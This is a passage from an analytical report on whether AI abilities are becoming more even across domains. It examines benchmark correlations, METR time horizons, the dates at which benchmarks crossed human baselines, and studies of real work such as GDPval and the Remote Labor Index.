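Hernández-Orallo found no sign of diminishing returns in either experiment. He proposed that the reverse might hold for AI, with stronger correlations among more able agents as long as the tasks are hard enough for them, but he considered his data too limited to show this. The programs he tested had hardly any general factor to weaken, so the results are weak evidence about language models. His approach would still be a good check on Krakauer's conclusion. Researchers could give weak and strong language models tests matched to each group's ability and see whether the correlations are still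 lower among the strong models.

### What falling correlations would mean for one model

If correlations between benchmarks are falling even after correcting for score ceilings and narrower groups of models, models are becoming less alike in their strengths and weaknesses. That makes choosing the right model for a task more important and a single overall score a poorer guide.

A lower correlation between benchmarks does not necessarily mean that each model's scores are more spread out. As with people, a correlation of r implies a typical spread within one profile of about √(1 − r) standard deviations, measured across the group. A fall in r from 0.90 to 0.72 would raise this spread from 0.32 to 0.53 standard deviations. But the standard deviation can change too. In the example with general strength and test-specific deviations, it falls from 15.8 points to 9.4 on each test, so the spread within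 a typical model is 5 points in both groups (calculated here).

Correlations can even fall while every model becomes more even. Suppose four models have mathematics scores that stay the same, and their developers start to work on a shared weakness in using computers:

| | Mathematics | Computer use, before | Computer use, after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 20 | 60 | 50 and 10 |
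| Model B | 75 | 25 | 35 | 50 and 40 |
| Model C | 80 | 30 | 60 | 50 and 20 |
| Model D | 85 | 35 | 45 | 50 and 40 |

The gap shrinks in all four models, but the correlation drops from 1 to −0.2 because some developers made more progress than others. If they had all raised their computer-use scores by 30 points, the gap would have shrunk to 20 points in every model and the correlation would have stayed at 1.

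Correlations between benchmarks could therefore fall whether individual models' abilities became more even or less even. To tell which happened, researchers would have to compare each test's scores from before rescaling with a human baseline.

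## Task length in human time, compared across domains

Human working time has the same unit in every domain, so it can serve as a baseline for comparing them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with 50% probability. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

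The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. A reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), puts the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

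Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. For a task of length t and a model with horizon h:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty. The slope β averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks (calculated here).

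Individual tasks follow the curve only loosely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons in different domains range from minutes to many hours, so a standard deviation in minutes would depend almost entirely on the longest ones. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between two horizons is the number of doublings that separate them. A horizon of 100 minutes is 5.6 doublings above one of 2 minutes, and so is a horizon of 100 hours above one of 2 hours. (Whether each doubling is an equal gain in ability is a separate question, as it is for other scales.)

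### The comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, alongside METR's own tasks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. METR ran almost no new tests. It took published AI scores and found or estimated how long people need for the tasks:

| Data | What it tests | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|
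| METR's own tasks | Software and research | Timed professionals, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | A METR researcher's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes, depending on difficulty |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | The same researcher's times on 28 questions |
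| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | A guess at how students should divide three hours among 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Very difficult science questions | The average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Using a computer from images of the screen | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Published records of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
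| RLBench | Robot tasks | Length of the demonstrations |
| Tesla | Driving | Distance between driver interventions, converted to time at assumed speeds |

The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. The horizon on mock AIME doubled about every three months.

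Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Poor tools may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failures. METR doubts that poor tools explain the low results on WebArena, where models can read a page's structure instead of looking at it. Tesla's self-driving software improved most slowly, its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

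Many of these figures are rough. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated which horizon would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method and was never off by a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, where β is much higher than 0.6, the shortcut overstated how fast the horizon grew.

METR also raised its time estimates for some tasks to account for people who fail them. On Mock AIME, it assumed that a strong student solves the last question only 10% of the time. By this report's rough calculation, that question would take about 24 minutes under METR's assumptions about how students divide their time, but about four hours after the adjustment. A three-hour exam can therefore yield time horizons of several hours.

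### What the growth rates imply for spread

Two domains with the same doubling time keep the same ratio, while the difference between them in minutes grows. To see what happens with unequal doubling times, take a leading domain with a horizon of 100 minutes that doubles every four months, and a lagging domain that starts at 2 minutes (calculated here):

| | Leading domain | Lagging domain | Difference in minutes | Ratio |
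|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 2 | 98 | 50 |
| After a year, if the lagging domain doubles every 6 months | 800 | 8 | 792 | 100 |
| After a year, if it doubles every 4 months | 800 | 16 | 784 | 50 |
| After a year, if it doubles every 3 months | 800 | 32 | 768 | 25 |

Even in the last row, where the lagging domain is catching up, the difference in minutes grows almost eightfold. At those rates, the two domains would meet in about 5.6 years.

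METR's growth rates do not show the gaps between domains narrowing. The ratio between the time horizons for software and computer use stayed roughly constant. The mock AIME horizon doubled each year relative to the horizon for METR's software tasks, and the software horizon grew about fivefold a year relative to the driving horizon (calculated here). Faster growth in one domain narrows a gap only while that domain is behind.

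This limit applies to any set of domains that each keep a constant doubling time. If a domain starts at a doublings and gains b doublings a year, the variance across domains after y years is:

Var(a) + 2y · Cov(a, b) + y² · Var(b)

If the domains that start behind grow faster, the middle term is negative and the spread can shrink at first. But the last term grows with the square of time, so unless all the growth rates are equal, the spread eventually widens as the fast domains overtake the slow ones and move further ahead. Lasting convergence requires the leading domains to slow down or the lagging ones to speed up.

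The evidence that computer use kept pace with software is weak. METR says it is highly uncertain about OSWorld, and a "similar" rate could match any row of the table above. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to judge whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate.

METR used the best model at each date in each domain, and Tesla's driving software is a different system from the language models. The results therefore show how unevenly the field was advancing, which may differ from how uneven any one model's abilities were.

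### How precise the horizons are

In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of software tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. With the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR did not retest GPT-3, so the trend since 2019 combines old estimates with new ones.

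The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though both estimates are for software and come from largely overlapping task sets. If two domains had those doubling times, the ratio between their task lengths would change by a factor of 1.5 a year (calculated here). A difference of that size between domains is therefore poor evidence that the unevenness is widening or narrowing.

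In the same month, METR published a researcher's account of the method's limits, which included these points:

- Horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.
- The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
- Reasonable choices about how to average the human times can change horizons by more than 25%.
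- A 50% horizon of a few hours does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more.

The researcher also gives one of the few comparisons within a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR originally estimated its software horizon at 122 minutes, about 60 times longer (ratio calculated here). Without a coffee-making horizon for an earlier model, we cannot tell whether that gap has narrowed.

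METR still defends the long-run growth rate, arguing that its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so random errors in individual timings hardly affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, supports this defence. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

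If two domains had errors of that size in opposite directions, the ratio between them would be wrong by a factor of about 5. That could account for the differences among software, mathematics and science, but not for a 50-fold gap between those three domains and computer use.

METR's harder tasks may have gone to stronger people, an untested bias that could make the doubling time itself wrong. METR also worries that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

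### Does human time measure difficulty for a machine?

Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and compared it with the time people take. The two matched well overall, but tasks that take people 2 minutes were hardly easier for the models than tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

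In computer use, nearly 70% of the doublings from 2 minutes to 100 lie between 2 and 30 minutes (calculated here). If that range were as flat for computer tasks as for software tasks, the 50-fold gap would overstate how far behind the models were. This is only a possibility, because Nguyen and Fithian studied only software tasks.

METR agrees that the method works only where human time strongly predicts a model's success, so it left a domain out of the main comparison if β was below 0.25 for more than half the models. One of the excluded domains was video, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would imply a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's skill. In freelance programming, the price of a job did not predict success either, and METR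 could not explain why.

These exclusions are sensible, but they limit the measured spread to domains where longer tasks are also harder. Nguyen and Fithian cite later research that found that human time only weakly predicts success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, so the exclusions may leave out a large share of tasks.

On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer computer-use benchmark, a task's difficulty for people only partly predicts its difficulty for agents, meaning models that act through software tools. Agents found 76.3% of the tasks that are hard for people hard, but also 44.4% of the tasks that are easy for people. They used more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success also depended on perception and interaction. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software "transfer only partially" to computer use.

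### The task set fills up

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's software tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An unreliable software horizon also makes its ratio to the horizon in any other domain unreliable.

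METR responded by building harder tests. It published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

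If a working week is 40 hours, computer use would need a horizon of about 48 minutes to still be 50 times behind a week-long horizon (calculated here). GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, so it can do much of this work, but the score does not show whether the ratio has changed. METR's method could convert the score into a horizon using the benchmark's estimated human times, but the result would be doubtful because those times are only weakly related to success.

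The update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models fail at every task of a given type, even the short ones, that type has no measurable horizon and can't be included in a spread measured in doublings. The comparison can therefore leave out the weakest domains.

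AI agents' abilities may vary more within software than a single time horizon suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If both kinds of task took people equally long and β were 0.6, those success rates would imply horizons that differ by a factor of about 16 (calculated here).

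Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap between benchmarks and real research work. He estimates that, at 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as what OpenAI measured internally for matching models. He also argues that the gap is growing. However, his benchmark figures are extrapolations through Epoch AI's index, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would shorten an 80% horizon considerably. METR warned in 2025 that benchmark tasks are probably easier than real ones, and said it did not know whether horizons on the two differ only by a constant factor or also grow at different rates.

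## The dates at which benchmarks reached human level

Comparing task lengths across domains requires human working times for every task. A simpler measure uses only each benchmark's crossing date, when the best AI score first equalled the human baseline. Dates that are far apart show that AI reached human level in some domains long before others, while dates that are close together may make its abilities seem to have evened out. Using crossing dates also avoids the choice between scales of ability, unless the dates come from a fitted scale, as in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta*.

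### The two main charts

The best-known data come from Douwe Kiela and his co-authors, who published a chart of AI and human performance in 2021 and updated it in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses their figures for 12 benchmarks in domains ranging from handwriting and speech recognition to general knowledge and code, with results from 1998 to 2023.

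For a score X, the chart shows:

scaled score = (X − human baseline) / |starting score − human baseline|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. It becomes −1 (−100 in Our World in Data's version), and the human baseline becomes 0. If the starting score is 20 and the human baseline is 80, a score of 65 becomes −0.25. Every line therefore starts at the same height, whether the starting score was 5 points below the human baseline or 50.

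Models matched human performance on GLUE, a set of language tasks, less than a year after its release. According to Contextual AI, progress has been slightly slower on benchmarks introduced since GPT-3, because researchers made the tests harder and began giving models few or no worked examples.

AI had not reached human level on at least four of the 12 benchmarks when the data ended. Visual Capitalist (2023) named grade-school mathematics and code generation as areas where AI had not yet matched people, and Contextual AI named BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-4 also scored below the expert baseline on MMLU, with 86.4% against 89.8%.

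The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has a similar chart of 11 benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. It shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. The chart has one point per year, so readers can date a benchmark's crossing of 100% only to within a year. That uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 3.5 months (calculated here), enough to hide a good deal of bunching in the dates.

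### Crossing dates since 2020

Computer use is one of two weaknesses in the AI Index that have changed since early 2026. On OSWorld, computer science students complete about 72% of the tasks, and Stanford HAI put the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 66.3%. But Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists a score of 72.6% from 11 December 2025 for software that combined Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on its own, and the best agent had reached 90.2%.

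The other was reading analogue clocks, which ClockBench tests. The AI Index's summary gives scores of 50.1% for the best model and 90.1% for people, while its chart gives 50.6% and 90.7%. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that the best model had reached 66.7% by mid-September. That is still well below the human score. The best model's score rose 37 points in the six months to March and 16 in the next six (calculated here).

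Models score close to the human baseline of 83.7% on SimpleBench, which tests everyday reasoning with trick questions. The SimpleBench website lists Claude Fable at 81.9%, below this baseline, but has crossed out the claim that people beat every model. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% on 8 September, although Tabbit could not recheck the original leaderboard.

Scores rose abruptly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, which he described as effectively human parity.

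| Benchmark | What it tests | Release | Human baseline | Crossing date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 2020 | 89.8% (experts, estimated) | Between March 2023 and September 2024 | OpenAI's published scores |
| GPQA Diamond | Very difficult science questions | 2023 | 81.2% (experts) | Late 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| LongBench v2 | Questions about long documents | Around the start of 2025 | 53.7% (experts, 15 minutes) | At or before release | Stanford HAI |
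| OSWorld | Using a computer | 2024 | 72.4% (students) | December 2025 | Yutori |
| SimpleBench | Everyday reasoning | 2024 | 83.7% (nine people) | Probably September 2026 | Tabbit |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 2026 | 100% (human efficiency) | September 2026, at 99.9% | OpenAI |
| MMMU | College-level questions with pictures | 2023 | 88.6% (best expert) | Not by February 2026 (88.2%) | Stanford HAI |
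| WebArena | Using websites | 2023 | 78.2% | Not by early 2026 (74.3%) | Stanford HAI |
| GAIA | Multi-step questions for an assistant | 2024 | 92% | Not by September 2025 (74.5%) | Stanford HAI |
| ClockBench | Reading analogue clocks | 2025 | 90.7% | Not by September 2026 (66.7%) | Illingworth |
| *An Exam for Active Observers* | Visual tasks | 2026 | 96.1% (three people) | Not at release (3.5%) | The exam's own paper |

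### How far apart the dates are

The six crossing dates have a standard deviation of 12 months, if MMLU's falls in the middle of its interval, in December 2023. Depending on where in that interval the true date lies, the figure could be anywhere from 10 to 15 months. (All calculations in this part are this report's own.)

Models reached the human baselines for MMLU, GPQA Diamond and LongBench v2, which mainly test knowledge and reading, by about the start of 2025. The standard deviation of these three dates is 6 months. Models reached the baselines for computer use, everyday reasoning and unfamiliar games between December 2025 and September 2026, with a standard deviation of 4 months. The two groups' average dates are 22 months apart.

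The groups differ in period as well as domain, so the fall from 6 months to 4 could reflect the kind of task, faster progress or chance. Three dates in each group are far too few to tell which.

### Why faster progress bunches the dates

Suppose that domain i starts gᵢ units below its human baseline and that every domain advances at the same speed, v units a year. The model crosses the baseline after Tᵢ years:

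Tᵢ = gᵢ / v

Dividing every gap by the same number divides their standard deviation by that number too:

SD(T) = SD(g) / v

Suppose the initial gaps to human level have a standard deviation of 1 unit and all domains advance at the same rate. The dates at which they reach human level then have a standard deviation of 2 years if the rate is half a unit a year, and 6 months if it is 2 units a year. The profile is equally uneven in both cases, because the distances between domains never change.

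A change of speed partway through can make the dates look as if they are converging. This example has five domains that start between 1 and 5 units below people:

| Initial gap | Crossing date at 0.5 units a year | Crossing date if the speed rises to 2 units a year after year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 2 | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| 3 | Year 6 | Year 4.5 |
| 4 | Year 8 | Year 5 |
| 5 | Year 10 | Year 5.5 |

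In the last column, the crossings are two years apart at first and then six months apart, even though each domain stays exactly 1 unit behind the one before it.

AI progress may have sped up enough to shorten the delays between different domains reaching human level. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster pace, a two-year delay would shrink to about ten months (calculated here). Kiela and his co-authors' chart can't be used to correct for the speed-up, because its scaling makes all the initial gaps look the same size.

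Domains can also reach human level on the same date while advancing at different speeds. Suppose AI starts 1 unit below human level in one domain and gains 1 unit a year, while in another it starts 4 units below and gains 4 a year. It reaches human level in both after one year. A year later it is 1 unit above human level in the first and 4 units above in the second, so the gap is again 3 units, but the order has reversed. The two abilities are even only around the date they reach human level.

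### Benchmarks without a crossing date

A standard deviation of the dates at which models reached human level leaves out every benchmark on which they still trail people, and these are often the most important ones for measuring unevenness. If models matched people on ClockBench in 2028, the spread of the dates in the table would jump, although models have had this weakness all along.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include these benchmarks. For ClockBench, it would use the fact that models needed more than a year to reach the human baseline. It can also handle MMLU, where the date models reached human level is uncertain, and LongBench v2, where a model already scored above the human baseline at release, with 57.7%.

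The usual method measures each benchmark's age from its release date and reduces the estimated share still uncrossed whenever models reach human level on one. Models crossed OSWorld about 20 months after its release. Five of the 11 benchmarks in the table were still uncrossed and under observation at that age, so this reduces the estimated share by a fifth.

Among the six benchmarks with a crossing date, the median time from release to crossing is about 16 months. Including the other five raises the median to about two years. Both medians are rough figures calculated for this report from approximate release dates.

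This assumes that a benchmark whose records stop early is otherwise like the rest, and that somebody is still testing the best models on it. The AI Index reports that no model had reached the human baseline of 74.4% on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos. But the top-scoring model was a small one, at 66%, and the leaderboard included neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models may have passed the baseline without anyone recording it, so Video-MMMU is not in the table.

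Statistical methods can't supply a human score that nobody measured. In a 2025 competition, robots in simulated homes fully completed at most 12.4% of household tasks. Stanford HAI gives no human score for comparison, so its results can't be used to date when robots reach human level on these tasks.

### Tests built around current failures

The list of benchmarks changes in response to the models. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes ClockBench's approach as "easy for humans, hard for AI". According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, that benchmark's questions were also meant to be easy for people but challenging for the models of the time. Kelly and colleagues chose questions for *Humanity's First Exam* partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to fail them.

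Researchers have little reason to build a test for a skill that models have already mastered. Choosing tests this way makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it distorts the dates at which models appear to reach human level, because many early crossings of that level are never recorded. Most recorded crossings come after a benchmark's release, so a wave of new benchmarks can produce a cluster of crossing dates a year or two later.

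New tests can also show that models still fall short in a domain where they reached human level on an older test. OSWorld's tasks take people a median of roughly two minutes, while those in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best model in the *OSWorld 2.0* paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. GPT-6 Astra later scored 72.6%, but the two figures are not comparable because the later one includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work offline. The December 2025 date in the table therefore applies only to short computer tasks.

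### Which people and which system

The stricter the human baseline, the later models reach it, sometimes by years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, already above the online workers' score of 34.5%, but it took another two and a half to four years for any model to match the estimated score for experts. On GPQA Diamond, the choice between the two expert baselines changes the date by only about three months, the time between o1 beating the lower one and o3 beating the higher one.

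Small human samples also make the dates uncertain. Nine people took SimpleBench, answering 25 questions each, and averaged 83.7%. Even if they were all equally able, that average would have a standard error of about 2.5 points (calculated here). Claude Fable scored 81.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 86.6%, both close enough to the human average that the crossing could easily have happened one model earlier or later.

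OSWorld shows how much the date depends on what counts as an AI system:

- The software that scored 72.6% in December 2025 made ten attempts at each task and chose between them. With one attempt and only Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 66.0%.
- In February 2026, an agent from Lenovo reached 74.5% with a single attempt, but it could write code as well as use the mouse and keyboard.
- In April, Kimi K2.6 became the first general-purpose model on the official list to pass the baseline without such help, at 73.1%. A specialised model, Holo3, scored 80.4% on the same date.

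Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official test, just below the human score of 72.4%, but Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists it at 72.5%, just above.

Different systems set the records on different benchmarks, so the dates describe the whole field. If one company's model matches people at mathematics and another company's model matches them at computer use a month later, the dates are close together, but each model may still be very uneven.

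### What would make the dates informative

Dates that fall close together show that people are losing their lead on many tests within a short time. This matters to employers and regulators who have to prepare for the change, whether or not any model's abilities are becoming more even.

Evidence about evenness requires following one line of models. Here are the first OpenAI models to reach four of the baselines in the table:

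| Benchmark | Earlier OpenAI model | First OpenAI model at or near the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4o, 88.0% | o1-preview, September 2024 (92.3%) |
| GPQA Diamond | o1, 77.3% | o3, late 2024 (87.7%) |
| OSWorld | o3, 23.0% | GPT-5.4, around March 2026 (75%) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (99.9%) |

The standard deviation of these dates is 10 months, compared with 12 months for the whole field on the same four benchmarks (calculated here, again using December 2023 for MMLU). OpenAI's models have not yet reached human level on ClockBench, where their best score is GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.7%, so even this short list would be misleading without ClockBench as a fifth entry.

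Multiplying each delay by the speed of progress converts time back into ability. If domain i crossed its baseline at Tᵢ and advances at vᵢ units a year, its distance from human level at a later date t is about vᵢ(t − Tᵢ). The standard deviation of these distances is the spread of the profile on that date. Each domain's speed has to be measured separately, but on a common scale. Epoch AI's indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity can't provide these speeds, because Epoch AI rescales all three to the same overall pace.

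Correcting for the rate of improvement can reverse the conclusion. If two domains cross their baselines a year apart and both gain 6 points a year, they are 6 points apart. If two others cross six months apart but gain 14 points a year, they are 7 points apart, so the pair with the closer dates has the larger gap in ability.

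## Performance on real work tasks

Crossing dates, like most of the evidence so far, depend on which benchmarks researchers happened to build. Researchers who study real work choose tasks less arbitrarily, because they take them from jobs that people do for pay. They ask professionals to judge the results, because a presentation or a floor plan has no answer key. They divide ability into domains by practical skill, using wages or market prices to help decide which skills count.

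### The consultants' experiment of 2023

The best-known early study gave the jagged frontier its name. Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 employees of the Boston Consulting Group and randomly assigned them to use no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to it. About half did 18 tasks in developing a new product, which the researchers considered within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality.

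The rest of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers had chosen this case because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4.

The experiment tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. It showed that relying on a model could lead skilled people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Because it tested only one model, it can't show whether AI abilities have become less uneven over time.

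### GDPval: samples of work from 44 occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of paid work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each, chose the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of digital work. The resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For a public set of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's. They weren't told which was which, but Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Pay determines which occupations are included, but each has five tasks in this set, so better-paid occupations don't count for more in the overall score.

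OpenAI's models improved quickly. The win rate against the experts was 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues chart win rates by sector but do not calculate their spread. They report that every model had low win rates in some sectors, while the strongest models came close to parity with experts in others, such as government, retail and wholesale trade. GPT-4o's win rate averaged only 12.5%, so it can't have been near parity in many sectors, and the gap between sectors in percentage points probably grew.

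As with the MMLU scores, some of that growth would appear even if the gaps in ability stayed constant. If two sectors were always 1 log-odds unit apart, one on each side of the average, GPT-4o would win about 8% of comparisons in one and 19% in the other, and GPT-5 would win 28% and 51%. The gap would roughly double, from 11 percentage points to 23 (calculated here). If the spread across sectors doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, that would not be evidence that the models' abilities had become more uneven.

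The sector and occupation figures are also imprecise. Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals graded each attempt, but five tasks are a small sample of an occupation. A 39% win rate has a standard error of 7 to 22 points for an occupation and 3 to 10 points for a sector, depending on how much of the variation is between tasks (calculated here). If the standard error for an occupation is near 22 points, a ranking of occupations by win rate would be mostly noise.

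The same results show clearer patterns when divided in other ways. Claude did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Graders liked Claude's layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Which of the two models looks more uneven could therefore depend on how much the graders care about appearance. GPT-5 also did worse when the prompts were less than half as long and it had to work out where to find the data and how to approach the job.

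Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in benchmarks like GDPval are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter test. It uses 240 projects, most of them from people who had done the work for clients on the freelance website Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours. Evaluators compare an AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects judged acceptable.

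At release in October 2025, no system succeeded on more than 2.5% of the projects. The last column below weights each success by the cost of the human's work. The percentages of the total were calculated for this report.

| System | Share of projects | Share of total price |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 0.4% |
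| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Weighting projects by pay at least halves every score, because the systems succeeded mainly on cheap projects. But there were so few successes that success on one expensive project could have changed this result.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree 94% of the time (calculated here). Mazeika and colleagues also reviewed every piece of work marked as a success again, which matters more than the agreement rate.

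The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, reports, interactive charts and a singer's voice separated from the accompaniment. Many failures were in architecture, game development and web development, where the systems struggled to look at their own work and correct it. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. In some sets of 3D images, the same house looked different from one view to the next.

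Three newer models did much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives automation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 15, 20 and 38 of 240 projects (calculated here). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 but gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Part of the rise is due to the Center's improvements to the software around the models, which included a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work.

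The update gives examples by project type but no rate for each type. Of the three models, Fable 5 drew the most accurate floor plans, and its ring design was far better than earlier attempts, but a client would still have rejected both. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

Rates by type would be hard to interpret at these levels. Suppose the 23 categories were the same size and a model was equally good at all of them. It would have no successes in about 18 categories at an automation rate of 2.5%, and in about four at 15.8% (calculated here). Successes could therefore appear in more categories in 2026 than in 2025 without any change in how even the model's abilities were.

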